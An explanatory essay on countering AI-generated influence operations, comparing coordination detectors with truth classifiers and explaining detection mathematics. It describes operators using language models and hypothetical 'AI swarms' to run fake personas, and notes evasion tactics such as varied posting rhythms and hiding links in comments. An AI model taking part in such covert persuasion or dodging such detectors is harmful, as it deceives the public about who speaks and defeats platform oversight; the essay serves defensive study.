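# Targeting coordination rather than truth when countering AI-generated influence operations

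## What influence operations are and what defenders can look for

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion that conceals who is behind it or how many people take part. Governments, political parties, companies and marketing firms for hire all run such operations. Advertisers, lobbyists and campaigners also try to change minds, but normally under their own names. Definitions vary slightly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) mainly emphasises hidden identity or hidden intentions. Facebook's *Threat Report* on the years 2017 to 2020 emphasises coordination towards a strategic goal, and conveys deception only through the word "manipulate".

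Facebook had removed more than 150 of these operations by 2021. The running total in the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, Facebook's parent company, covers networks that came from 81 countries and targeted at least 135. Russia was the most frequent origin, with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14. These counts include only networks that Meta caught, so they partly reflect where its investigators looked. Meta identified some use of generative AI in every network it described in the report.

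The defenders are the platforms, the AI companies whose models the operators use, outside researchers and governments. They can check whether the posts are true, or they can ignore that question and look for signs that supposedly separate people are secretly acting together. People disagree about which approach works better now that language models write many of the posts.

### One campaign from client to audience

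In a hypothetical case, a construction consortium wants a city to approve a toll bridge, and the council votes in four months. The consortium pays a marketing agency, which agrees not to name its client. The agency sets up 200 social media accounts for fictional people, such as a nurse who commutes, a retired bus driver and a student. These accounts complain about traffic, link to real articles in the local paper and reply to councillors. The agency also rents 2,000 cheap accounts to like and share whatever the 200 post. Residents see the posts, and some share them. A reporter then writes that support for the bridge is growing.

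The traffic is bad, and the articles are accurate. "I sit in this jam every morning" is untrue when nobody is sitting there, but no fact-checker could test it. The operation misleads residents about who is speaking and how many speakers there are.

A language model can now help at each step, but more at some than others. Between client and agency, it mostly helps with office work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to draft and polish their work reports. They probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. One report explained how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook and keep the platform from noticing that the accounts were connected.

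When the agency builds its accounts, it can use a model to invent the people who supposedly run them. Meta calls accounts like these "full-stack synthetic personas". In one Russian network, the invented analysts had AI-generated profile photographs, biographies and videos in which the same nonexistent person talked to the camera. Operators still need to get the accounts themselves, and those behind another network that Meta removed appear to have bought some from account farms, which produce accounts in bulk for sale.

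The models do more in posting than in any other part of an operation. The Chinese operators generated short English comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, and likely fake accounts on X posted them beside links to legitimate news stories. A commercial operation in Israel connected its accounts to an AI company's programming interface so that they produced fitting comments automatically. Operators can also use a model to choose what an account does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned a customer that ran more than a hundred accounts for paying clients and used Claude to decide whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. A language agent is a program in which a language model makes such choices, with memory and a goal. An AI swarm is a group of many agents with lasting identities and a shared objective. Meta wrote in August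 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile actors use agents extensively at scale.

Operators can use a model to reply to real people in their audience and to summarize the operation's activity. The Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in August 2026 had ChatGPT write replies to real users of the newsletter site Substack, and one of them repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of their Telegram channels' activity. Attracting attention is harder, and most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the Chinese campaigns drew little or no visible engagement.

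No single defender sees this whole chain. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages.

### Actors, behaviour and content

The most common way to sort what defenders can examine comes from Camille François, then at the network analysis firm Graphika. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates manipulative actors (who is speaking), deceptive behaviour (how the accounts operate) and harmful content (what they say). In the bridge campaign, the actors are the consortium and its agency, the behaviour is running 2,200 accounts as if each belonged to a different person, and the content is complaints about traffic.

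In one of François's cases, the content, behaviour and actor were exposed at different times. On 11 September 2014 a number of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the story as a hoax. Later it became clear that the accounts had coordinated to create the impression of a spreading local panic. The platforms and the US government took several more years to confirm that the actor was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm". The hoax could be exposed quickly because it was possible to check whether a chemical accident had happened. The bridge campaign contains no claim that can be checked in this way, so anyone who began with its content would probably get no further.

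François also observed that different groups focused on different letters of this "ABC". American public debate was preoccupied with actors, technology companies had invested in policing behaviour, and governments mostly wanted to regulate content. She suggested that governments likely chose content because every user can read a post and form an opinion of it, while platforms hold most of the traces of actors and behaviour.

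A coordination detector is an automated system that falls under B, for behaviour. It flags groups of accounts based on coordination signals, meaning similarities in timing, links, reshares, wording or technical infrastructure that would be unlikely if the accounts acted independently. It may process the text of posts, but only to compare them with one another. A truth classifier is also automated but falls under C, for content, because it labels a claim or post true, false or misleading regardless of who posted it. Neither system identifies the client. Somebody has to do that by following payments, domain registrations or leaked documents, and François traces this side of the work to cybersecurity, where investigators were already used to tracking hostile groups.

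Other writers have extended the scheme. Alexandre Alaphilippe, according to Brookings, argued for adding a D for distribution, and Pamment added degree and effect in *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework*. These additions cover how far a campaign spread and how it affected people. A defender can misjudge either even after correctly identifying the actor, behaviour and content.

### How Facebook came to police behaviour

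Facebook turned the behavioural view into a rule in 2018. On 31 July, *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Gleicher, 2018) announced the removal of eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for breaking a ban on "coordinated inauthentic behavior". In December, Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the term in a video and distinguished it from "fake news" (Gleicher, 2018). *Facebook's Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an analysis of the takedowns, quotes the definition as covering groups of Pages or people who "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing".

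Gleicher (2019) gave the fullest statement of the reasoning a year later in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, writing that most of what such campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if authentic people shared it. He gave no figures for "most", and a company that would rather not judge political truth has its own reasons to prefer a rule based on behavior. The Columbia Journalism Review reported a further argument from Facebook in 2021. Facebook's staff had seen operations reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and had seen real people unwittingly share memes that operators had made, so the same image can appear on both fake and authentic accounts.

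By the time of its *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), Facebook had settled on the definition of such behavior that most later writing uses: coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts central to the operation. Researchers outside the company then borrowed and adapted the concept, as *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) recounts. Meta has meanwhile changed its own wording. Under its current rule, *Inauthentic Behavior*, a network qualifies if false identities are central to it and its operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has deleted an earlier condition that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, and has removed from the same rule a ban on misleading people about the popularity of content. Because of these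 changes, takedown counts from different years do not measure quite the same thing.

All these versions allow for a network that deceives without posting anything false. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026), a study of 49 networks that Meta removed, Appel, Kim and colleagues say the deception lies in hiding the coordination, or in misrepresenting who the participants are or what they want. Their leading example is Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that worked for the conservative group Turning Point USA. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (October 2020), Gleicher reported that the firm's fake accounts used stock photographs, posed as right-leaning Americans (in 2018 some posed as left-leaning ones) and mainly commented on news articles, on subjects from the presidential election to trophy hunting. An opinion about trophy hunting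 is neither true nor false, but readers were deceived if they believed an unpaid stranger held it.

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 centred on a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, with a website full of research. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copies from elsewhere on the internet, including a Cambridge University Press piece under the wrong professor's name. A truth classifier could pass every line of such an article because the scholarship may be sound, even though the byline and the institute are false.

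A policy that covers only fake accounts misses people who do damage together under their real names. In September 2021 Facebook added a separate policy on "coordinated social harm" that did not depend on inauthenticity. It immediately used the policy against a German conspiracy network, according to The Nation's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021).

### Coordinated, paid and artificially amplified activity

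Coordination, payment and artificial amplification are different things, though people often treat them as one. Accounts are coordinated when they act on a shared plan. Activity is paid when somebody receives money for it. Artificial amplification makes content look more popular than it is, with fake or bought views, likes, shares or followers.

Coordination, paid endorsement and artificial amplification can each occur without the others. Volunteers who all post at noon for their candidate are coordinated, but they are unpaid and their numbers aren't inflated. A celebrity who takes a fee for one endorsement is paid but doesn't coordinate with any other account. A restaurant that buys 5,000 followers has artificially amplified itself, but it may not be promoting any opinion.

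Operations combine these three features in different proportions. The network from Azerbaijan that Facebook removed in October 2020 was coordinated and amplified but relied mainly on authentic accounts. Real people managed thousands of Pages that looked like personal profiles, and they left pro-government comments in what appeared to be regular weekday shifts. Most of the engagement with those comments came from the network's own Pages. The Israeli operation in Meta's 2026 report had all three features. It was probably working for several clients, and its operators called their method "Mother-Child" because clusters of automated accounts commented on the posts of a few main accounts.

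Motive also makes influence operations harder to classify. In 2020 a group in Kosovo used a compromised comedy Page and six fake accounts to post memes and links to websites that copied Fox News. Appel and colleagues class it among networks that appeared to want money from politics and to have no political goal. Under a strict definition, it was not an influence operation, although its readers saw political posts from people who were not who they seemed. Facebook's 2019 policy put financially motivated spam and fake engagement in a lesser category when fake accounts were not central to the activity. Penalties ranged from warnings and demotion (showing a post to fewer people) to removal.

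These distinctions matter a good deal for a coordination detector. The volunteers at noon show real coordination, so a detector that flags them has measured correctly but picked out the wrong people. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) describes distinguishing orchestrated operations from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd as a persistent challenge. It is even harder to tell from the posts whether anyone was paid.

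### What it would mean for one detector to outperform another

Researchers score detectors with three ratios. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that the detector was right to flag. Recall is the share of real targets that it found. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flagged.

Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to influence operations. A detector flags 1,800 accounts, of which 800 belong to the operations and 1,000 are organic, meaning their owners act only for themselves. Its recall is 80% (800 of 1,000) and its false positive rate is about 0.1% (1,000 of 999,000). But its precision is 44% (800 of 1,800), so most of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong. When targets are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If the platform demands stronger evidence and flags only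 500 accounts, 450 of them correctly, precision rises to 90% and recall drops to 45%.

Real error rates can look just as different depending on the denominator. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, which cover content enforcement in general, about one removal in ten was a mistake, so precision was roughly 90%. Those mistakes made up less than 0.1% of all the content people produced, which approximates the false positive rate.

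Recall is the hardest of the three to estimate, because nobody knows how many operations went undetected. Meta concluded in August 2026 that behavioural detection remains effective against AI-enabled operations, noting that behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis had exposed the networks it disrupted. This is good evidence that the methods find some networks, but it can't show how many others left no such signals. Appel and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own data.

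There is also a problem of comparing like with like. A truth classifier's scores normally refer to false claims, and a coordination detector's to linked accounts. A truth classifier with perfect scores would miss the whole bridge campaign, while a perfect coordination detector would leave alone a dangerous rumour that one sincere person started. "Outperform" needs a common yardstick, and people in this debate have at least six in mind:

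- More operations found, including those whose claims are true or impossible to check.
- Fewer innocent people flagged, above all activists and others who coordinate openly.
- Earlier detection. A coordination detector needs several accounts to act before it has anything to compare, and a truth classifier needs a claim that somebody can check. An AI company may have a head start on both: Anthropic, in remarks that WDBO reported in September 2026, said it may see an operation on Claude "while the operation is still being built".
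- Harder evasion, measured by what it costs an operator to escape the detector once its workings are known. Rewording a post costs almost nothing with a language model.
- Less harm. The Burke Institute's Facebook Pages had about 200 followers when Meta removed them, so that takedown, however accurate, cannot have spared many Facebook users much.
- Less interference with speech, which depends on what happens after the flag as well as on who receives it.

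A detector can win on one of these and lose on another. The sections that follow take them in turn.

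## The case for targeting coordination, and how coordination is detected

Residents who read posts from the bridge campaign's 200 accounts will probably think that 200 separate people are fed up with the traffic. The case for targeting coordination starts with this misperception. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, presents the fullest recent version of that case. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They also include Filippo Menczer of Indiana University, whose research group developed the standard method for detecting coordination, so the article is not wholly independent of the tools it recommends.

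### What makes a swarm different

The article defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

- They keep persistent identities and memory.
- They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to people's responses.
- They operate with minimal human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

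Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. In a swarm version of the bridge campaign, the commuting nurse persona would remember the lane closure it complained about last week and drop any argument that got no replies, while the retired bus driver persona would promote the same bridge in quite different words.

Schroeder and colleagues compare this with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation. They cite research in which 1% of users saw 70% of its content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that relying on human staff limited how quickly the agency could work and learn, and that AI could loosen those limits, though they don't attribute the weak result to technique alone. The finding also supports a less alarming reading, since producing more content does little for an operation that few people see.

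Much of the article is about what swarms could do, and it describes the harms as conditional. That caution fits what Meta had seen of agents by August 2026.

### Why faked independence matters

A crowd's agreement is informative only if its members reached their views separately. Suppose ten residents each have a 60% chance of judging correctly whether the bridge would shorten journeys, and a newcomer to the city starts out 50% sure that it would. If all ten independently post comments saying it would, the odds in favour are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the newcomer should be 98% sure. If one resident wrote all ten comments, they count as one opinion, and she should be only 60% sure. If an agency wrote them and would have said yes regardless of the truth, they provide no evidence, and she should stay at 50%.

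Schroeder and colleagues make this point through the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of pooled judgments to beat those of experts, which depends on people judging independently. They argue that people update their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. A swarm could exploit this by planting the same narrative in communities that normally disagree, making it appear to have support from every side. Real people may then repeat the narrative, adding real support to the faked support.

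The newcomer's calculation doesn't depend on whether the bridge would really shorten journeys. Even if a fact-checker confirmed that it would, she would still have a false belief about her neighbours. To correct that belief, a defender has to find out who is behind the comments.

The authors also have a political reason for looking at provenance and coordination. They say this would avoid "the intractable role of a central arbiter of truth". Their concern is who gets to decide what counts as misinformation, not whether anyone can judge truth, and in the same passage they describe professional fact-checkers as remarkably accurate and consistent. A platform can require speakers to be real and independent without taking a side on the bridge.

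This seems right about the facts that an investigator has to establish. Login records or payments can settle whether one agency runs both the nurse and the bus driver, even when nobody can forecast the traffic. But somebody must still judge which ways of acting together are illegitimate. Schroeder and colleagues would give platforms and regulators much of that job, while warning that politicians could use badly designed mandates as weapons.

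### What they would have defenders build

Their first line of defence is for platforms to scan live traffic continuously for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits of how they use the results. The authors doubt that companies would do this voluntarily, because inauthentic accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users often can't tell a sophisticated bot from a person. They suggest commercial penalties, such as removing non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. Companies would also have to disclose promptly when they flag an account, with a process for handling false positives.

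Users would get optional "AI shields". A shield would label posts that probably come from a swarm, briefly explain where they came from, and let the user hide them or move them down the feed. The shield could compute its scores locally to protect privacy. Users' anonymised feedback could serve as an early warning system, although a swarm could abuse it by approving its own propaganda and falsely reporting its opponents.

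They also propose testing detectors in simulations, which they think may be the only reliable way to study swarm behaviour, since defenders can't inspect an opponent's agents. AI agents would act out a campaign inside an artificial network that copies a platform's connections, posting rhythms and recommendation system, and researchers would use the resulting traces to recalibrate their detectors. The weakness is that a detector tuned on simulated swarms may learn patterns specific to the simulation.

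Parts of the plan still depend on what posts say. The proposed monitors would look for shifts in how closely accounts' narratives align, which requires some analysis of what posts mean, though not of whether they are true. The plan also proposes clearly labelled defensive agents that spread accurate information, which would require someone to decide what is accurate. The authors call these agents perhaps the most perilous of their countermeasures.

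The article acknowledges that detection has limits. Varied posting rhythms and slang that suits the setting can evade detectors built to catch synchrony. Operators could train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots campaigns, which themselves often come in sudden bursts. Some people may also have good reasons to use a personal AI tool, such as lacking time or not writing the local language well. The proposed measures are therefore meant to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered, but they aren't expected to prevent it. The article argues for a policy and doesn't test a detector against a swarm.

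### From shared posts to a similarity score

The *Science* article cites *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) for the claim that defenders can find coordination in suspiciously similar behaviour. The paper's method assumes that authentic users act somewhat independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The method needs no labelled examples of past operations.

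An analyst begins by guessing what behavior might reveal that the accounts are coordinated. If the agency wants one article to reach as many people as possible, its accounts will keep sharing the same link, so the analyst records links. Pacheco and colleagues also used retweets, images, hashtags, posting times and account names. In one of their cases, 23 Twitter accounts took the same username within five days.

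The records form a table with a row for each account and a column for each item. The entry *c*<sub>aj</sub> is the number of times account *a* shared item *j*. Network scientists treat the same table as a bipartite network, in which links run only between accounts and items. The least active accounts are usually dropped at this stage, because two accounts that have each shared one post give analysts very little to compare.

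That cut can exclude many accounts. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, a successor to the method from the same Indiana group, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) require an account to have at least ten qualifying posts and ten different items that were each used by at least ten accounts. They apply this test separately to retweets, hashtags and links. Across their nine datasets of operations that a platform had identified, only about half of the operations' accounts (4,937 of 9,822) passed for any of these, and the rest could not be flagged however closely they coordinated. In one Chinese operation, 124 of 699 passed.

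The next step is to give popular items less weight, since many unconnected people share them. Silva and colleagues use this version of a standard weight, the inverse document frequency (IDF):

$$\mathrm{idf}_j = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of accounts and *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number that used item *j*. Multiplying the count by the weight gives the account's TF-IDF value for that item, where TF stands for term frequency:

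$$x_{aj} = c_{aj}\,\mathrm{idf}_j$$

Each account now has a list of numbers, one per item, and the cosine similarity compares two such lists:

$$s_{ab} = \frac{\sum_j x_{aj}\,x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

The numerator grows with every item that both accounts shared, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 (no items in common) and 1 (the same items in the same proportions).

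Suppose account A shared posts p1, p2 and p3, account B shared p1 and p3, and account C shared p3 and p4. Few people shared p1, p2 or p4, so each has a weight of 3, while p3 went viral and has a weight of 0.1. A and B have two posts in common, so if the analyst ignores the weights and counts every post as 1, their similarity is 2/(√3 × √2), or 0.82. A and C have only the viral post in common, so their similarity is 1/(√3 × √2), or 0.41.

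With the weights, the score for A and B becomes

$$\frac{3^2 + 0.1^2}{\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2 + 0.1^2}\;\sqrt{3^2 + 0.1^2}} = \frac{9.01}{12.74} \approx 0.71$$

The bottom of the fraction is the same for A and C, but the top shrinks to 0.1², so their score is 0.01/12.74, or about 0.001.

| Pair | Posts in common | Unweighted similarity | Weighted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | p1 (rare), p3 (viral) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
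| A and C | p3 (viral) | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| B and C | p3 (viral) | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The weighting keeps A and B similar, because they both shared a rare post, and almost erases the other two links. How weak those links become depends on the formula. The weights of 3 and 0.1 come from the simpler version, ln(*N*/*n*<sub>j</sub>), for posts that 5% and 90% of accounts shared. The formula from Silva and colleagues has an extra 1, so even a post everybody shared keeps a weight of about 0.69. With their formula, A and C would score 0.04.

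### Deciding which links to keep

Most pairs of active accounts have something in common, so the analyst needs a similarity cut-off. In their study of retweets, Pacheco and colleagues kept the 0.5% of links with the highest similarity. This is simple and strict, but a percentage cut-off always leaves some links, even in a dataset where nobody is coordinating.

A fixed similarity score has a different problem, which is that very active accounts look alike by chance. Accounts that use hashtags hundreds of times will all end up using most of the popular ones. Silva and colleagues correct for this with a null model, which simulates the similarities that would arise if accounts picked their items at random. Every share can be listed with the account in one column and the item in the other. Shuffling the item column doesn't change how active each account is or how popular each item is, but it breaks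 any tie between particular accounts.

A full shuffle for every comparison would take too much computing, so they approximate it by drawing items at random from the list. They make *B* = 100,000 draws for each combination of activity levels and count how many produce a similarity at least as high as the real one. If that count is *β*<sub>ab</sub>, the p-value of the pair is

$$p_{ab} = \frac{1 + \beta_{ab}}{1 + B}$$

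A low value means that two accounts this active would rarely look so similar by chance. In hashtag data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity, about 0.74, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged both. Fewer than 1% of the random draws for the less active pair were that similar, compared with more than 90% for the more active pair. Under random sharing, the typical similarity between two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used ten hashtags to above 0.9 when each had used 500.

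The p-values still need care because there are so many pairs of accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, and if none of the accounts coordinated, a cut-off of 0.01 would flag roughly 500,000 pairs by chance. Silva and colleagues don't correct for this. They use the p-values to rank accounts by suspicion and say that the combined scores are not calibrated probabilities.

Their null model also doesn't account for topics, communities or timing, so two keen birdwatchers who independently share the same obscure posts could appear coordinated. It may miss real coordination too, because it estimates popularity from data that includes the operation. An operation with enough accounts can make its own posts look popular and therefore unremarkable.

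### Finding groups and checking them by hand

After removing the weak links, the analyst looks for groups of accounts. Pacheco and colleagues mostly used connected components, which are sets of accounts joined by chains of the remaining links. If the cut-off is loose, this method can group two unrelated accounts because each resembles a third. Community detection algorithms reduce this problem by looking for sets of accounts with many links to each other and few to accounts outside the set.

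Another method is to score each account by its position in the network. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, used eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts linked to many others that are themselves well connected. An operation's accounts tend to resemble many others, whereas a very close resemblance between two accounts may just mean that two friends share the same taste. Scoring position uses many weak similarities that a strict cut-off on individual links would discard.

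These steps produce a list of accounts that behave alike, but Pacheco and colleagues say the list doesn't establish intent or authenticity. They recommend that people inspect the groups, and their results show why. Around the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they found three clusters, totalling 315 accounts, that circulated the same images. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. They also found groups on both sides in tweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation.

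The largest group found on one day before the 2018 US midterm elections had 404 accounts. All of them had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were certainly acting together, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether people who lend their accounts to a campaign app are deceiving anyone, and a similarity score can't help with that. "Share" buttons on news websites cause a more ordinary version of the same problem, because they make strangers post identical messages.

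### Near-simultaneous posts and shared links

Coincidence is a less plausible explanation when accounts share the same links at nearly the same time. If two Facebook Pages each share a link at a random moment in the same day, the chance that they do so within 30 seconds of each other is about 1 in 1,440. Even if they had 1,000 links in common, we would expect less than one such match on average. Real Pages don't post at random moments, because a news alert can prompt many of them to post at once, so the usual method also requires repeated matches.

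Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues (2020) developed coordinated link sharing detection in *It takes a village to manipulate the media*, using about 250,000 links to Italian political news from the 2018 and 2019 elections. To set a threshold for suspiciously fast sharing, they took the 10% of links that spread most quickly and found the median time these took to reach half of their shares. They then identified the Pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly shared the same links within that time of each other, using the 90th percentile as the cutoff for repetition.

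Before the Italian election of 2022, Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2023) used a stricter threshold in *A Workflow to Detect, Monitor, and Update Lists*. With an interval of 30 seconds and a minimum of 26 rapid shares, they identified 435 accounts, nearly all of them Facebook Pages and public groups. They checked these accounts' best-performing posts every six hours until election day and searched for other accounts sharing the same material. They found 66 new coordinated accounts from political posts and 554 from posts on any subject.

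Some operators had already adapted by moving links into the first comment under a post, which the software didn't scan, so the researchers also matched the text inside images and the wording of messages. They describe three operations they found, one political, one seeking advertising clicks and one religious, and the detector couldn't tell these motives apart.

Researchers disagree about how short the interval should be. According to *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread*, a study of Covid-19 misinformation, one earlier group used one second to find networks of bots and one minute to find coordinated accounts in general. *Do you hear the people sing?*, which examines French protests, uses five minutes because longer intervals chained unrelated users into huge clusters. Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson (2023), in *Inductive detection of influence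 operations via graph learning*, went up to 100 minutes. They observe that many takedowns have relied mainly on near-simultaneous link sharing, which careful operators can stop doing.

Any fixed interval is somewhat arbitrary, since it treats a gap of 29 seconds as suspicious and one of 31 as innocent. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, let the evidence fade gradually. For two accounts *u* and *v*, the strength of the link is

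$$w_{uv} = \sum_k \sum_{\Delta t} \frac{e^{-\beta \Delta t}}{n_k - 1}$$

The first sum runs over every item *k* that both accounts used. The second runs over the gaps Δ*t* between one account's use of the item and the other's next use of it. Here *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of accounts that used the item, and *β* sets how fast the evidence fades.

Suppose *β* is 0.1 per minute and 11 accounts used a hashtag. Two accounts that used it two minutes apart gain 0.082, and two that used it an hour apart gain only 0.0002. If 1,001 accounts had used the hashtag, two that used it two minutes apart would gain just 0.0008. Iannucci and colleagues choose *β* separately for each kind of action, taking the value that divides the network most clearly into groups. This accounts for the different natural speeds of retweets and hashtags without needing labelled data from earlier operations.

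### Comparing what posts mean

Accounts can also coordinate by posting the same message, and the simplest detectors look for identical text. Pacheco and colleagues expected in 2020 that operators would use a language model to paraphrase their posts. They therefore ignored the wording and linked accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day, reasoning that a campaign would still target the same audiences.

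Luceri, Pantè and colleagues compared meaning more directly. They used a language model to turn each tweet into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then linked two accounts if at least one pair of their tweets had embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. They excluded retweets, and also tweets of fewer than four words because these matched too easily.

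This method can tolerate some rewording, but it also flags people who simply agree with each other. A hundred real commuters complaining about the same traffic jam will write similar posts. Language models can also vary a message enough to make the similarity harder to detect.

Some researchers build the network from posts instead of accounts. In their survey of the field, *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) explain that the two forms are interchangeable because every post can be traced to its author. An analyst can cluster the posts first and then look up who wrote them.

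Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, scored whole channels on the messaging service Telegram by combining how varied a channel's vocabulary was, how much its posting came in bursts, how often it repeated phrases used by other channels, and how similar its posts were in meaning. Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel, scored high on similarity of meaning but came last overall, largely because it posts in Russian and so shared almost no phrases with English-language channels. They conclude that no single indicator is enough. The study is weak evidence for their formula because it covered only six channels and the ranking depended so much on language.

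### Combining several signals

An operation's accounts don't all do the same thing, so looking for one kind of trace usually misses some of them. When Luceri, Pantè and colleagues linked accounts by shared web addresses, the network included 77% of the known accounts in Chinese operations but only 44% of those in a Cuban one. Linking accounts by shared retweets included 58% of the Chinese accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones. These figures count any known account with a link to another account, and many organic accounts had links too.

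The researchers then fused five networks (retweets, rapid retweets, links, hashtag sequences and text) into one, which connects two accounts if any of the five does. The fused network included 84% of the Chinese accounts and 97% of the Cuban ones.

Iannucci and colleagues point out that when networks are fused in this way, operators can hide an account's links to the rest of the operation among meaningless ones by having it like or follow large numbers of random users. They prefer to use a multiplex network, which keeps each kind of action in its own layer, and search for groups across the layers. However, a group that is obvious in one layer can break into fragments when the algorithm has to fit the other layers at the same time.

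Silva and colleagues combine the evidence numerically. Suppose two accounts have p-values of 0.05 for retweets, 0.04 for hashtags and 0.10 for links. None is striking alone, but their product is 0.0002. Multiplying exaggerates the evidence when the signals overlap, as they would if the accounts always put the same hashtags beside the same links. The researchers acknowledge that their indicators are not independent. Multiplying gave the best results on average, but no version of their method was best for every operation.

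### Detection on TikTok

Most of these methods were developed on Twitter, where retweets and links leave a clear record. TikTok's feed depends more on what people watch than on whom they follow, reposting is relatively rare, and the message is often in the sound or the picture. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) adapted the account-similarity method to TikTok and applied it to 1.35 million videos about the US presidential election that 362,000 users posted between August and October 2024.

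Some of the signals carried over directly, including identical hashtag sequences, links to the same websites and posts within the same few minutes. For speech, the researchers transcribed the audio and compared the transcripts using embeddings. For visuals, they used a model that measures how alike two videos look. The rules required two accounts to post matching speech or nearly identical videos at exactly the same second on at least two occasions.

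In August, hashtag sequences exposed 68 accounts whose usernames all began with the name of one presidential candidate. Their videos carried the same watermark, and over a third had AI-generated voices. In September, the same signal exposed 68 entirely different accounts. Their videos showed political footage on one half of the screen and something unrelated, such as chocolate-making, on the other, possibly to hide that the footage was copied. The speech comparison found 42 accounts that posted identical audio at the same moment over different pictures, a connection that comparing only the pictures would have missed. Much of the audio appeared to be a synthetic imitation of a candidate's voice.

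Different signals mostly led to different accounts, even within what looked like a single campaign. The researchers found three sets of accounts promoting a candidate, one through shared links, one through matching speech and one through matching video, with little overlap between them. A defender who relied on one signal would have removed only part of the campaign.

The researchers had no list of known operations to check against. Two people inspected the clusters and looked for further signs of coordination, such as similar usernames, copied profile pictures and reused videos. This is strong evidence that many of the accounts were working together, but it doesn't show who ran them or why. Some clusters weren't mainly political. Accounts in one sold both Republican and Democratic merchandise, and accounts in another promoted stock-market videos.

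TikTok's interaction features were poor signals of coordination. Users can place their video beside someone else's (a Duet), play a clip of it before their own (a Stitch) or answer a comment with a video. Many people who respond to the same popular video are just joining in, and the Duet and Stitch networks contained no suspicious clusters. The video-reply network did contain a cluster of very active users who shared hashtags and argued for particular candidates. They didn't post in sync or repeat one another's messages, and the researchers concluded that they were ordinary partisans.

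## The case for judging truth, and how it is automated

A coordination detector is supposed to leave ordinary partisans alone, as the TikTok researchers did with their video-reply cluster. Those who favour judging truth object that these partisans may be spreading falsehoods, and that a false belief does the same damage whoever spread it. A parent who hears that a vaccine causes infertility may cancel the appointment whether the claim came from a troll farm or a neighbour. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* cites research linking misinformation to vaccine hesitancy and weaker support for climate action, and research in which repetition alone made people more likely to believe misinformation.

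### Falsehoods from people acting openly

In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (*Science*, 2024), Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg studied 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter during the 2020 presidential election. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, accounted for 80% of the fake news the panel shared. Sharing of other political news was less concentrated, with 11,199 people accounting for 80% of it. These supersharers of fake news reached 5.2% of registered voters on the platform. Women, older adults and Republicans were overrepresented among them, and their average age was 58, according to Horizons' *Fake-news supersharers*. They appeared to retweet repeatedly by hand rather than use automation.

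If these people acted independently, a coordination detector should not flag them. But the study does not establish who wrote the stories, so influence operations may have produced some of what the supersharers shared.

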